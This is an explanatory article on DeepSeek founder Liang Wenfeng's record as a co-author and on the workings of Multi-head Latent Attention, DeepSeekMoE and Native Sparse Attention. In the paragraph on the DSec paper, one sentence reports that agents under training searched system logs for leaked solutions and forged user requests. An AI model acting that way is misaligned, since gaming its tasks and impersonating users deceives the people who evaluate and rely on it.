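# Liang Wenfeng as a researcher: his part in DeepSeek's papers on attention and mixture-of-experts models

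## Liang Wenfeng and the DeepSeek papers he has signed

Liang Wenfeng is the founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that builds large language models and releases many of them for anyone to download. He studied at Zhejiang University, where he earned a bachelor's degree in electronic information engineering in 2007 and a master's degree in information and communication engineering in 2010. His master's thesis was on algorithms that let a cheap motorised camera track a moving target. As a student he began applying machine learning to financial markets, and in 2016 he co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades this way. High-Flyer bought thousands of graphics chips for AI work, and in 2023 Liang founded DeepSeek with the fund's backing.

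His name is also on more than a dozen of DeepSeek's technical papers. The three designs from those papers most often linked to him are Multi-head Latent Attention, DeepSeekMoE and Native Sparse Attention. All three make large models cheaper to train or run.

### The ideas behind the papers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates them one at a time. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network.

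In the attention step a token draws information from the tokens before it. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with each key so far, and the better the match, the more it takes of the corresponding value. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, write the output for token $t$ as

$$\mathbf{o}_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\alpha_{t,i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,j}}\,\mathbf{v}_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=e^{\mathbf{q}_t^{\top}\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{d_k}}$$

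where $\mathbf{q}$, $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the query, key and value vectors and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The fraction makes the weights add up to one. If only two tokens are in play and their exponents are 2 and 0, the $\alpha$ terms are about 7.4 and 1, so the output is 88% one value and 12% the other.

Earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. But to write each new token, the chip has to fetch the whole cache from memory, and it does little arithmetic with what it fetches, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write. When the model reads a prompt, it handles many tokens at once, and computing power is the limit instead. Yuan and colleagues cite estimates that attention takes 70–80% of the time to produce a token once the text reaches 64,000 tokens.

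Standard multi-head attention (MHA) needs a large cache because it runs many attention operations, or heads, in parallel, and each head stores its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention (GQA) shrinks the cache by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek has since shrunk it much further. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about 1/437 of the figure for the company's first model. The first model therefore needed about 390 kilobytes per token, or about 25 gigabytes for a text of 64,000 tokens.

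The feed-forward network works on each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits it into many smaller networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Such models need a way to keep the router from sending too many tokens to a few experts.

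### Which papers carry his name

The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), in *梁文锋狙击战* (2026), counted 11 papers signed by Liang over three years. Its list starts with *DeepSeek LLM*, on the company's first general language model, and ends with DSec, a September 2026 paper on infrastructure for training agents. The count is too low, even though the article is admiring and calls him 梁圣 (roughly "Liang the Sage").

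One omission is the paper on Engram, a lookup memory that lets a model retrieve stored patterns instead of computing them. According to a 13 January 2026 headline on DoNews' *梁文锋* page, which indexes the outlet's stories about Liang, he signed the paper. Another omission is a 2024 conference paper on Fire-Flyer AI-HPC, DeepSeek's computing cluster.

Leiphone also leaves out *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, all of which list him. It says this is because Liang is rarely the first or corresponding author (a contact named in the paper) on these flagship reports. But the same is true of the V3 report, which Leiphone includes. With all five additions the total is 16, and there may be others.

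The flagship reports describe whole models, while each of the shorter papers addresses one technical problem, and several of their solutions later appear in the models. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is about the shortcuts that carry information past a layer. An earlier design had widened these shortcuts into several mixed streams, which reduced stability. mHC restricts the mixing so that a signal can again pass through unchanged.

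*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is about speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. DSpark estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted and checks fewer of them when the servers are busy. In live service, it sped up generation for each V4-Flash user by 60–85% over DeepSeek's previous method, at the same total throughput. V4.1-Flash combines DSpark with mHC, Engram and DeepSeekMoE, and Liang signed the papers on all four.

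*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DSec, a system of isolated computing environments in which DeepSeek trains and tests agents, models that run commands and edit files to complete a task. The paper also reports that agents sought answers in unintended ways, such as searching system logs for leaked solutions or forging requests from the user.

| Date | Paper | Subject | Authors | Liang's place | Is he a contact? |
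|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | *DeepSeekMoE* | Mixture-of-experts design | 17 | Last | — |
| 2024 | *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* | Computing cluster | 52 | 17th | — |
| Dec 2024 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Whole model | About 200 | Alphabetical | No, shared address |
| Feb 2025 | Yuan and colleagues | Native Sparse Attention | 15 | 14th | Yes, one of four |
| Sept 2025 | *DeepSeek-R1*, in *Nature* | Training a model to reason | 194 | 106th | — |
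| Dec 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Whole model | About 260 | Alphabetical | — |
| Dec 2025 | Xie and colleagues | mHC, connections between layers | 20 | Last | No, Zhenda Xie |
| Jan 2026 | *Engram* | Lookup memory | 14 | Last | — |
| June 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4* | Whole model | — | Alphabetical | — |
| July 2026 | Cheng and colleagues | DSpark, faster generation | 33 | Last | No, the five lead authors |
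| Sept 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Whole model | Several hundred | Alphabetical | No, shared address |
| Sept 2026 | Huang and colleagues | DSec, environments for agents | 131 | Last | No, shared address |

A dash marks an unconfirmed entry. The figures for DeepSeekMoE, Fire-Flyer AI-HPC, R1 and Engram come from citations in later DeepSeek papers, which give only the name "W. Liang" and omit contact details. Press reports confirm that this is Liang Wenfeng for every paper except Fire-Flyer AI-HPC, where it is very probably him.

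Leiphone's list is the only source here for Liang's authorship of four more papers: *DeepSeek LLM* and *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* from 2024, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* from 2025, and *DeepSeek-V2*, the May 2024 paper that introduced Multi-head Latent Attention. *DeepSeek-V2* matters most of the four for Liang's reputation as a researcher, but DeepSeek's later papers cite it under the company's name, so their reference lists don't show who wrote it.

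### How to read the author lists

In the reports on whole models, Liang's position in the author list doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The V3 report orders people by first name, so he comes between Wen Liu and Wenjun Gao. DeepSeek also divides the V3 authors into "Research & Engineering", "Data Annotation" and "Business & Compliance", and it lists Liang, its chief executive, under "Research & Engineering". It does the same in *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

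This is weak evidence that DeepSeek regards Liang as part of the technical staff, because he runs the company that drew up the lists and the V3 list does not record who did what. Damai Dai, the first author of the DeepSeekMoE paper, appears under the same heading as Liang, with nothing to distinguish him from anyone else there.

The order of the 194 names on the R1 paper is slightly more informative. Eighteen people come first, from D. Guo to Z. Gao, and then the alphabetical order starts again with A. Liu. Liang is not among the first 18, who seem to be a lead group, although the citation has no labels to confirm this.

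The order of names means more on papers with shorter author lists. In much of machine learning, the people who did most of the work are listed first and the senior person who directed or supported it is listed last. Liang is last on DeepSeekMoE, mHC, Engram, DSpark and DSec. DSpark seems to follow this custom. Its first author, Xin Cheng, belongs to both Peking University and DeepSeek, and its last three names are two Peking University researchers and then Liang, as one would expect if supervisors from both institutions were listed last.

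But a last author may have posed the problem and argued over every experiment, or may only have run the organisation that paid for the chips. Where these papers credit particular people for the work itself, they name people other than Liang. Xie and colleagues mark Zhenda Xie, Yixuan Wei and Huanqi Cao as "core contributors" and give Xie as the corresponding author. DSpark gives its first five authors equal credit and lists them as the contacts.

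The Native Sparse Attention paper departs from the pattern by listing Liang fourteenth of 15 authors and Wangding Zeng, also of DeepSeek, last. But it is the only paper in the table that clearly gives Liang's own address. The four contacts on its front page are Jingyang Yuan, the first author, and Ming Zhang at Peking University, and Zeng and Liang at DeepSeek. A contact author agrees to answer questions about the work and often supervised it. Liang's listing as a contact is the best evidence in the author lists that he was close to a particular piece of research, though it doesn't show which part was his.

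Leiphone describes Liang as the corresponding author of DSec and credits him with the foresight behind it, but the paper's front page supports neither claim. It gives the company's general research address as the only contact and marks the first 15 authors with a dagger; Liang is not among them. Fan Jialai (2026), in the news report *DeepSeek最新智能体论文*, keeps to what the page supports, noting that the paper has more than 130 authors and lists Liang last.

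Liang did not sign some of the papers on methods and software that DeepSeek uses. The method that V3 uses to balance the load on its experts comes from a 2024 paper by five people, including Dai but not Liang. It was still in use two years later, when V4.1-Flash extended it to handle images and text separately. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning method used to train R1, dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which has nine authors, not including Liang, although Leiphone presents the method as the central breakthrough of the R1 paper. Liang is also not among the three authors of the 2026 paper that Huang and colleagues cite for DeepSeek Harness, the company's software for running agents.

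Liang's name is missing from some DeepSeek papers, so the company does not add its chief executive to every paper as a courtesy. His name on a short author list therefore probably reflects some involvement, though how much is unclear from the list. His absences are also evidence against treating him as the source of DeepSeek's methods in general, since two of the most important methods came from papers he did not sign.

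## How Multi-head Latent Attention and DeepSeekMoE work

DeepSeek introduced DeepSeekMoE in January 2024 and Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA) that May, in DeepSeek-V2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes both designs again and gives the settings used in DeepSeek-V3, the model that made them widely known. MLA shrinks the KV cache, which mainly makes a model cheaper to run. DeepSeekMoE reduces the computation for each token, which makes a model cheaper both to train and to run.

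### Compressing keys and values

MLA puts a bottleneck between the token's vector and the keys and values that standard multi-head attention (MHA) would store in full. V3 represents a token as a vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ of 7,168 numbers. One learned matrix shrinks this to a vector $\mathbf{c}_t$ of 512 numbers, and two more matrices expand $\mathbf{c}_t$ into keys and values for all 128 heads:

$$\mathbf{c}_t=W^{DKV}\mathbf{h}_t,\qquad \mathbf{k}_t^{C}=W^{UK}\mathbf{c}_t,\qquad \mathbf{v}_t^{C}=W^{UV}\mathbf{c}_t$$

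The model stores only $\mathbf{c}_t$ of these vectors. Unlike in grouped-query attention (GQA), every head has its own keys and values, because each has its own slice of the expanding matrices. The drawback is that the keys and values for all 128 heads must be computed from the same 512 numbers.

Expanding every stored vector again for each new token would save memory but add a great deal of arithmetic. The model avoids this by multiplying in a different order. For a query $\mathbf{q}$ and an earlier token $j$,

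$$\mathbf{q}^{\top}\left(W^{UK}\mathbf{c}_j\right)=\left(W^{UK\top}\mathbf{q}\right)^{\top}\mathbf{c}_j$$

On the left, the model expands each cached vector before comparing it with the query. On the right, it transforms the query once and compares the result directly with the short cached vectors. Suppose each vector and matrix were a single number, with a query of 3, an expanding factor of 2, and cached values of 5 and 7. Then 3 × (2 × 5) = 6 × 5 and 3 × (2 × 7) = 6 × 7, but the version on the right multiplies by 2 only once, however long the text is.

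The values work the same way. Each head first takes its weighted sum of the compressed vectors, then expands only the total. Since $W^{UK}$ now acts only on the query and $W^{UV}$ only on the output, engineers can merge them into the existing query and output projection matrices, which is called absorption.

### Why position needs its own key

Attention must also account for word order. V3 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the score between two tokens reflects the distance between them. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, explain why RoPE conflicts with absorption. If the model rotated the expanded keys, the score would become $\mathbf{q}^{\top}R_{j-i}W^{UK}\mathbf{c}_j$, where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between tokens $i$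 and $j$. The query would then need a different transformation for every cached token, so absorption would no longer reduce the arithmetic.

DeepSeek therefore leaves the compressed part unrotated. The model computes a second key of only 64 numbers from the token's original vector, rotates it, and stores it beside $\mathbf{c}_t$. All heads share this key, though each has its own query to match it. The two comparisons then add up to one score:

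$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf{q}_i^{C\top}\mathbf{k}_j^{C}+\mathbf{q}_i^{R\top}\mathbf{k}_j^{R}}{\sqrt{128+64}}$$

The superscript $C$ marks the part that carries content and $R$ the part that carries position.

Wang and Kantarcioglu note that MLA did better than MHA in DeepSeek's own V2 tests, which is odd for a design that discards information. They suspect the reason is the separate position key, which also makes absorption possible. But they found no ablation (a test that removes or changes one component) that would settle the question.

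### How much memory MLA saves

Each of V3's 128 heads uses a key and a value of 128 numbers each, so MHA would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. MLA stores 512 + 64 = 576, about 1.8% as many. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, MLA needs about 70 kilobytes per token instead of 4 megabytes. A text of 64,000 tokens needs 4.5 gigabytes instead of 256.

Press accounts of MLA often say that its cache is 5–13% the size of MHA's, or that it cuts the cache by 93.3%. Neither figure is in the V3 report, and both use other baselines. Comparing the same 576 numbers with several kinds of attention, all with heads of size 128, shows that the baseline makes a large difference.

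| Compared with | Numbers stored per token per layer | MLA's share | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHA, 128 heads (V3's own settings) | 32,768 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| MHA, 32 heads | 8,192 | 7.0% | 93.0% |
| MHA, 16 heads | 4,096 | 14.1% | 85.9% |
| GQA, 8 groups | 2,048 | 28.1% | 71.9% |

More than one baseline can give a cut of about 93%, so the percentage alone doesn't show which was used. V3's cache is about 82% smaller than that of DeepSeek's first model, which needed about 390 kilobytes per token.

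The 1.8% figure somewhat overstates MLA's advantage, because it compares MLA with a model that nobody would be likely to build. Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, calculate that MHA with V3's dimensions would need 470 million parameters in each attention layer, against 174 million for MLA. Compared with GQA, the more realistic alternative, the saving is closer to 70%.

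### What outside researchers found about MLA

Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, estimate that during text generation MHA does about one arithmetic operation for each byte of cache it reads, while an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 295 in the time it takes to read that byte. MLA reads one short vector and uses it as both key and value for every head. It therefore does roughly two operations per byte for each head, or 256 with V3's 128 heads, which is close to the chip's limit. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) also puts the increase over MHA at more than a hundredfold, and argues that hardware designers should now focus less on attention and more on the links between chips.

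Those extra operations slow MLA down on some hardware. In *GLM-5* (2026), the report on its model of the same name, the Chinese company Zhipu AI points out that each head in MLA compares 576 numbers per cached token during generation, against 128 in GQA. Zhipu also says that DeepSeek chose V3's number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800, and that this number doesn't suit other chips. Zhipu used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which reduced the computation needed to generate text and left the computation needed for training unchanged.

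Geens and Verhelst simulated one attention layer serving one user on a range of chip designs. MLA was usually fastest, and it slowed much less than MHA as the text grew. They also found that full absorption isn't always best. For each head, the merged query and key matrix holds three times as many numbers as the two it replaces, so recomputing it at every step was usually faster than reading it from memory. Storing it was better only on chips with little computing power relative to their memory speed. Memory still limited speed on all the commercial chips they considered. This is consistent with the estimate by Zadouri and colleagues, which counts only the cache. When serving a single user, the chip also has to read the layer's weights, which it would otherwise read once for many users.

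MLA has a more serious weakness when several chips split the attention heads between them. Every head needs the whole compressed vector, so every chip keeps a full copy, whereas in GQA each chip can store only the keys and values for its own heads. With the heads split over eight chips, GQA with eight groups stores 256 numbers per token per layer on each chip, while MLA still stores 576. DeepSeek limits the duplication by splitting V3's attention over only four chips and sending different users' requests to different groups of four.

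Zadouri and colleagues propose using two compressed vectors of half the size, each serving half the heads, so that two chips can divide them. A model of 1.47 billion parameters averaged 60.0% across their tests with this design, against 59.1% with MLA. The design also delivered up to twice the throughput in serving benchmarks. The speed advantage matters more than the 0.9 points, since the models tested were hundreds of times smaller than V3.

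The evidence on quality is mixed. *TransMLA* (Meng, Tang et al., 2025) proves that any GQA model can be rewritten as an MLA model with the same size of cache, but not always the reverse. MLA can therefore represent more, though training won't necessarily find the better solution. In practice, developers choose MLA to get a smaller cache. Zhipu tested MLA with a smaller cache, storing 576 numbers against 2,048 for GQA, and MLA scored lower, with 48.9 against 53.3 on the reasoning benchmark BBH and 33.5 against 38.5 on the coding benchmark HumanEval.

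Zhipu traced much of the gap to its optimizer, the procedure that updates the model's weights. When the optimizer updated each head's matrices separately, MLA's scores rose to 51.8 and 36.7. *GLM-5* calls this a match, though GQA was still slightly ahead on both tests.

MLA's savings are clearest with long texts and many users. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled the memory needed to serve 32 users with 128,000 tokens each. V3 needed 762 gigabytes, most of it for the weights. Meta's Llama 3 405B, which uses GQA, has far fewer parameters but needed 1.4 terabytes, about one terabyte of it for the cache.

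### Converting other models to MLA

Most companies had already trained models with GQA or MHA, so several groups looked for ways to convert these models to MLA without training them from scratch. The main difficulty is again positional information, because the old models rotate every part of every key. Meng and colleagues first concentrate this information in a few dimensions, then remove the rotation from the other dimensions and compress these together with the values. This cut the cache of LLaMA-2-7B, which uses standard attention, by 93% and made the model up to 10.6 times faster on texts of 8,000 tokens. The conversion lowered its accuracy, and it needed further training on 6 billion tokens to recover most of the loss.

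Many newer models also rescale each key to a standard length, which stabilises training. The scaling factor depends on the expanded key, so it blocks absorption much as rotation does. In *MLAfication*, Wang, Xie and Ji (2026) replace the factor with a fixed average for each group of keys in each layer. In one layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, this average stayed between 0.819 and 0.831 as texts grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, so fixing it loses little.

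Wang and colleagues compared each converted model with the original after equal further training. For Qwen2.5-7B, cutting the cache by 44% lowered the average score across six commonsense benchmarks by 0.5 points, and cutting it by 81% lowered the average by 3.75. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, reached up to 5.35 times its original throughput. To avoid upsetting the balance between its experts, the researchers froze the experts and the router and retrained only 1.6% of the parameters.

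*GQLA* (2026) describes the reverse conversion, which regroups the heads of a trained MLA model so that they share a few sets of keys and values. Developers outside DeepSeek have also trained large models with MLA from the start, including GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3. Their choice is stronger evidence of MLA's value than any single benchmark, since they could have used GQA.

### Small experts and shared experts

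DeepSeekMoE changes the other half of the layer, the feed-forward network. Earlier mixture-of-experts (MoE) models often had 8 or 16 large experts per layer, and the router sent each token to one or two of them. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with this design. Each expert had to handle many unrelated kinds of text, and several experts learned the same common knowledge, which wasted parameters. The paper's front page gives Liang's own address beside those of Damai Dai and Zhifang Sui, so he is a contact for this paper as well as for the one on Native Sparse Attention.

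DeepSeekMoE splits each expert into several smaller ones and activates proportionally more of them, to make the experts more specialised. The total size and the amount of computation stay the same, but the router can choose from far more combinations of experts. Picking 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router picks 8 from 64, which allows 4,426,165,368 combinations.

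To reduce the duplication, the design also sets aside one or more shared experts that process every token. Dai and colleagues credit an earlier version of this idea to Rajbhandari and colleagues (2022), who used it for engineering reasons.

In V3, each MoE layer has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. The router works in four steps:

1. It compares the token's vector $\mathbf{u}$ with a learned vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ for each routed expert, which gives an affinity score between 0 and 1: $s_i=\text{sigmoid}(\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{e}_i)$.
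2. It picks the experts with the highest scores, eight in V3. This is the top-K choice.
3. It divides each chosen score by the sum of the chosen scores, so that the resulting weights $g_i$ add up to one.
4. It adds the weighted outputs of the chosen experts to the output of the shared expert and to the original vector:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{u}+\text{FFN}_{\text{shared}}(\mathbf{u})+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}}g_i\,\text{FFN}_i(\mathbf{u})$$

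This is how V3 gets by with 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, for any one token.

The main experiment in the 2024 paper compared DeepSeekMoE with GShard, an earlier Google design that picks two large experts per token. Dai and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model of each design on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same amount of computation per token. DeepSeekMoE scored higher on all ten benchmarks, including HellaSwag, a test of common sense (54.8 to 50.5), and TriviaQA, a trivia test (16.6 to 10.2). Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 1.808, compared with 1.867 for GShard. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to reach the same loss. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters for every token reached 1.806, so DeepSeekMoE was close to the best loss an MoE model of that size could reach.

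The evidence for small experts is stronger than for any particular number of shared ones. Performance improved steadily as the experts became smaller, but using one, two or four shared experts gave almost the same loss. Disabling the shared expert in the trained model and using one more routed expert instead raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414. This shows that the trained model relied on its shared expert, but a model trained without one would have learned to work differently.

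The 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE model performed about as well as DeepSeek's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with about 40% of the computation. It scored higher on TriviaQA (64.8 to 59.7) but lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (45.0 to 48.2).

### Balancing the load

Left to itself, a router can fall into a habit of choosing the same few experts. The others then get little training, and the chips that hold the popular experts become a bottleneck. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the training objective:

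$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_i f_iP_i$$

Here $f_i$ measures how often tokens choose expert $i$, $P_i$ is its average affinity score, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty makes the model worse at its main task, because it pushes tokens away from the experts that suit them best. Wang and Kantarcioglu also point out that if every expert has the same average score, the sum is the same however unevenly the tokens are distributed.

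V3 relies mainly on a different rule, which came from the 2024 paper that Liang did not co-author. The router adds a separate bias to each expert's affinity score when choosing the top eight. After every training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones by the same small amount, which was 0.001 for most of V3's training. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and their weights in the output still come from the original scores.

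Suppose a router picks two of three experts, A, B and C. One token's affinities for them are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, so the router picks A and B. Now suppose that, across all tokens, B has been overloaded and C underloaded for 51 steps, while A's load has been even.

| Expert | Affinity | Bias | Score for choosing | Chosen? | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.800 | Yes | 0.80 / 1.30 = 0.62 |
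| B | 0.60 | −0.051 | 0.549 | No | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | +0.051 | 0.551 | Yes | 0.50 / 1.30 = 0.38 |

C has replaced B, but its weight is still based on 0.50. The rule sends C more tokens without inflating the measure of how well C suits them.

DeepSeek tested the rule on two models, with 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters, training each once with auxiliary losses and once with the bias. The smaller model did better with the bias on nine of ten measures, and the larger model on eight.

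| Benchmark | Small, auxiliary loss | Small, bias | Large, auxiliary loss | Large, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 37.3 | 39.3 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| MBPP (code) | 36.6 | 35.8 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.1 | 29.6 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.9 | 11.1 | 37.2 | 39.6 |

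A further experiment in the V3 report suggests that the bias helps because it balances the load over a whole batch of texts. This lets experts specialise by subject. The older penalty required balance within each text, so even a text made up entirely of code had to use all the experts. When DeepSeek applied a penalty to whole batches instead, it worked as well as the bias. In models with 1 billion parameters, the loss was 2.258 with the penalty on single texts, and 2.253 with either the bias or the batch-wide penalty. Models with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

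Although DeepSeek calls V3's strategy "auxiliary-loss-free", V3 kept a very weak version of the older penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a text. Even if the load is balanced in training, some experts may get more work than others once the model is handling users' requests. DeepSeek therefore runs extra copies of the busiest experts and periodically updates which ones it copies, for example every ten minutes.

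### What V3 cost to train

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips. The whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. The base version, released in December 2024, beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks while using less than a tenth as many parameters per token.

The V3 report states that the $5.576 million covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure therefore leaves out the cost of developing MLA and DeepSeekMoE. Besides using these two designs, DeepSeek saved money by doing most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and scheduling the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time.

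## How Native Sparse Attention works and what its tests showed

MLA makes each token's entry in the KV cache smaller, but the model still reads every entry whenever it writes a new token. With Native Sparse Attention (NSA), the model reads only part of the cache. DeepSeek published NSA in February 2025, in a paper that lists Liang as one of four contacts. NSA is meant to reduce the time spent on full attention, in which each token attends to all the tokens before it. Full attention takes an estimated 70–80% of generation time at 64,000 tokens.

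Most earlier sparse attention methods took a model trained with full attention and then had it skip part of the cache. Yuan and colleagues argue that this pushes the model away from what it learned in training. They cite a finding that the 20% of the text that gets the most attention accounts for only 70% of the total.

Many of these methods also saved less time than expected from the computation they skipped. H2O skips tokens only while the model generates text, and MInference only while the model processes the prompt. Quest selects part of the cache separately for each attention head. This works badly with GQA because the chip must load every part selected for any head in the group. Other methods sort tokens into clusters, which blocks the training signal, so the model can't learn which tokens to select.

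### Three branches and their gates

NSA runs three kinds of attention side by side. One of them, the compression branch, gives the model a rough view of the whole text. A small network turns the keys of 32 consecutive tokens into one summary key, and a second network does the same for their values. A new summary starts every 16 tokens, so neighbouring summaries overlap, and a short passage that runs past the end of one lies entirely inside the next.

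The selection branch reads some passages in full. It divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens and picks 16 of them. Three are fixed (the first block and two recent ones), and the other 13 depend on the query.

The third branch is a sliding window over the 512 most recent tokens. Nearby words help so much in predicting the next one that a model can come to rely on them and never learn to use the rest of the text. Giving them a separate branch lets the other two learn long-range patterns. For the same reason, each branch has its own keys and values.

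The model then adds the three outputs together:

$$\mathbf{o}_t=g_t^{\text{cmp}}\,\mathbf{o}_t^{\text{cmp}}+g_t^{\text{slc}}\,\mathbf{o}_t^{\text{slc}}+g_t^{\text{win}}\,\mathbf{o}_t^{\text{win}}$$

Each gate $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the current token. The gates don't have to add up to one, so the model can raise or lower each branch's weight independently.

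### How the model chooses blocks

The model has to select the relevant blocks before it attends to their tokens. In NSA this takes little extra computation, because the compression branch has already compared the query with every block's summary and the selection branch reuses those scores.

Each 64-token block overlaps five summaries. Three lie wholly inside it and count twice, while the two that straddle its edges count once. If the five scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, the block scores

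$$0.01+2\,(0.02+0.05+0.03)+0.01=0.22$$

The model adds up these block scores over all the heads in a GQA group, and the whole group reads the blocks with the highest totals.

Reusing the scores also solves a training problem. Training can't make small adjustments to the selection itself, because a block is either in the top 16 or not. But the same scores determine how much each summary contributes to the compression branch's output, so training improves them through that branch.

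Yuan and colleagues tried two alternatives on a model with 3 billion parameters. One scored blocks with extra queries and keys, trained through an auxiliary loss. The other used a fixed formula taken from Quest. Both ended with a higher loss than NSA.

### Why whole blocks suit the chip

Graphics processors read a continuous stretch of memory much faster than the same amount of scattered data, so whole blocks of tokens load faster than tokens chosen individually. Selecting blocks loses little relevant information, because when one token matters to a query, its neighbours often do too.

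Having all the heads in a group use the same blocks matters just as much. DeepSeek's test model had 64 heads in four groups of 16. If each head picked its own 13 blocks, the chip might have to load 211 different blocks for a group instead of 16 blocks.

NSA also needed a new kernel, the program that carries out the calculation on the chip. FlashAttention-2, a widely used kernel for full attention, loads the queries of several consecutive tokens together, but under NSA those tokens may need different blocks. DeepSeek's kernel instead loads one token's queries for all 16 heads, which by design need the same blocks, and then fetches those blocks one after another. Every token needs about the same number of blocks, so the work divides evenly across the chip.

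### How much faster it is

With a context of 65,536 tokens, a query reads about 4,096 summaries, 1,024 tokens in selected blocks and 512 recent tokens. That is about 5,632 entries in total, and full attention reads about 11.6 times as many.

| Length of text | Entries read by full attention | Entries read by NSA | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 4.0× |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 2,560 | 6.4× |
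| 32,768 | 32,768 | 3,584 | 9.1× |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 5,632 | 11.6× |

The 11.6-fold speed-up in generating text is an expected figure that DeepSeek calculated from the number of memory reads, and it applies only to attention. If attention takes 70–80% of the time, the model as a whole would generate text about 2.8 to 3.7 times faster. The speed-up in attention can't exceed 16 times at any length, because the model adds one summary for every 16 tokens of text.

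DeepSeek used Nvidia A100 chips to time the two passes used in training. At 64,000 tokens, NSA was up to 9.0 times faster than a version of FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and up to 6.0 times faster in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Both NSA's kernel and that version of FlashAttention-2 were written in the programming language Triton. This makes it a fair comparison of the two designs, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be over the most highly tuned version of FlashAttention-2.

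NSA reduces memory reads and arithmetic but does little to reduce storage, because the model may select any block later and so has to keep the keys and values of every token.

### The tests and their limits

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with 27 billion parameters each, of which 3 billion are active for each token. One used full attention and the other used NSA. Both had GQA and DeepSeekMoE layers. They trained both models on texts of 8,000 tokens and then on texts of 32,000.

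| Test | Full attention | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Nine general benchmarks, average | 0.443 | 0.456 |
| LongBench (tasks on long texts), average of ten subsets | 0.437 | 0.469 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), answers up to 8,192 tokens | 0.046 | 0.121 |
| AIME 2024, answers up to 16,384 tokens | 0.092 | 0.146 |

NSA scored higher than full attention on seven of the nine general benchmarks. Its largest gains were on DROP, a reading test (0.545 against 0.503), and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics (0.520 against 0.486). Yuan and colleagues suggest that sparse attention filters out irrelevant text. That explanation is doubtful here because most of the prompts were short and the 16 selected blocks alone cover 1,024 tokens, so NSA probably skipped little text. The gates, the separate keys and values, or chance could explain the difference equally well.

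The LongBench result is better evidence. NSA scored higher than full attention on seven of the ten subsets, including HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from several documents (0.437 to 0.350). The comparison also included Exact-Top, which computes full attention and then keeps only the tokens with the highest scores. Although Exact-Top selects tokens using exact scores, the model it was applied to had been trained without sparsity, and it averaged only 0.423. This supports the argument for training with sparsity from the start. NSA also found a planted sentence at every position in texts of 64,000 tokens.

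Yuan and colleagues left out some LongBench subsets on which all the models scored poorly, so the averages cover only part of the benchmark.

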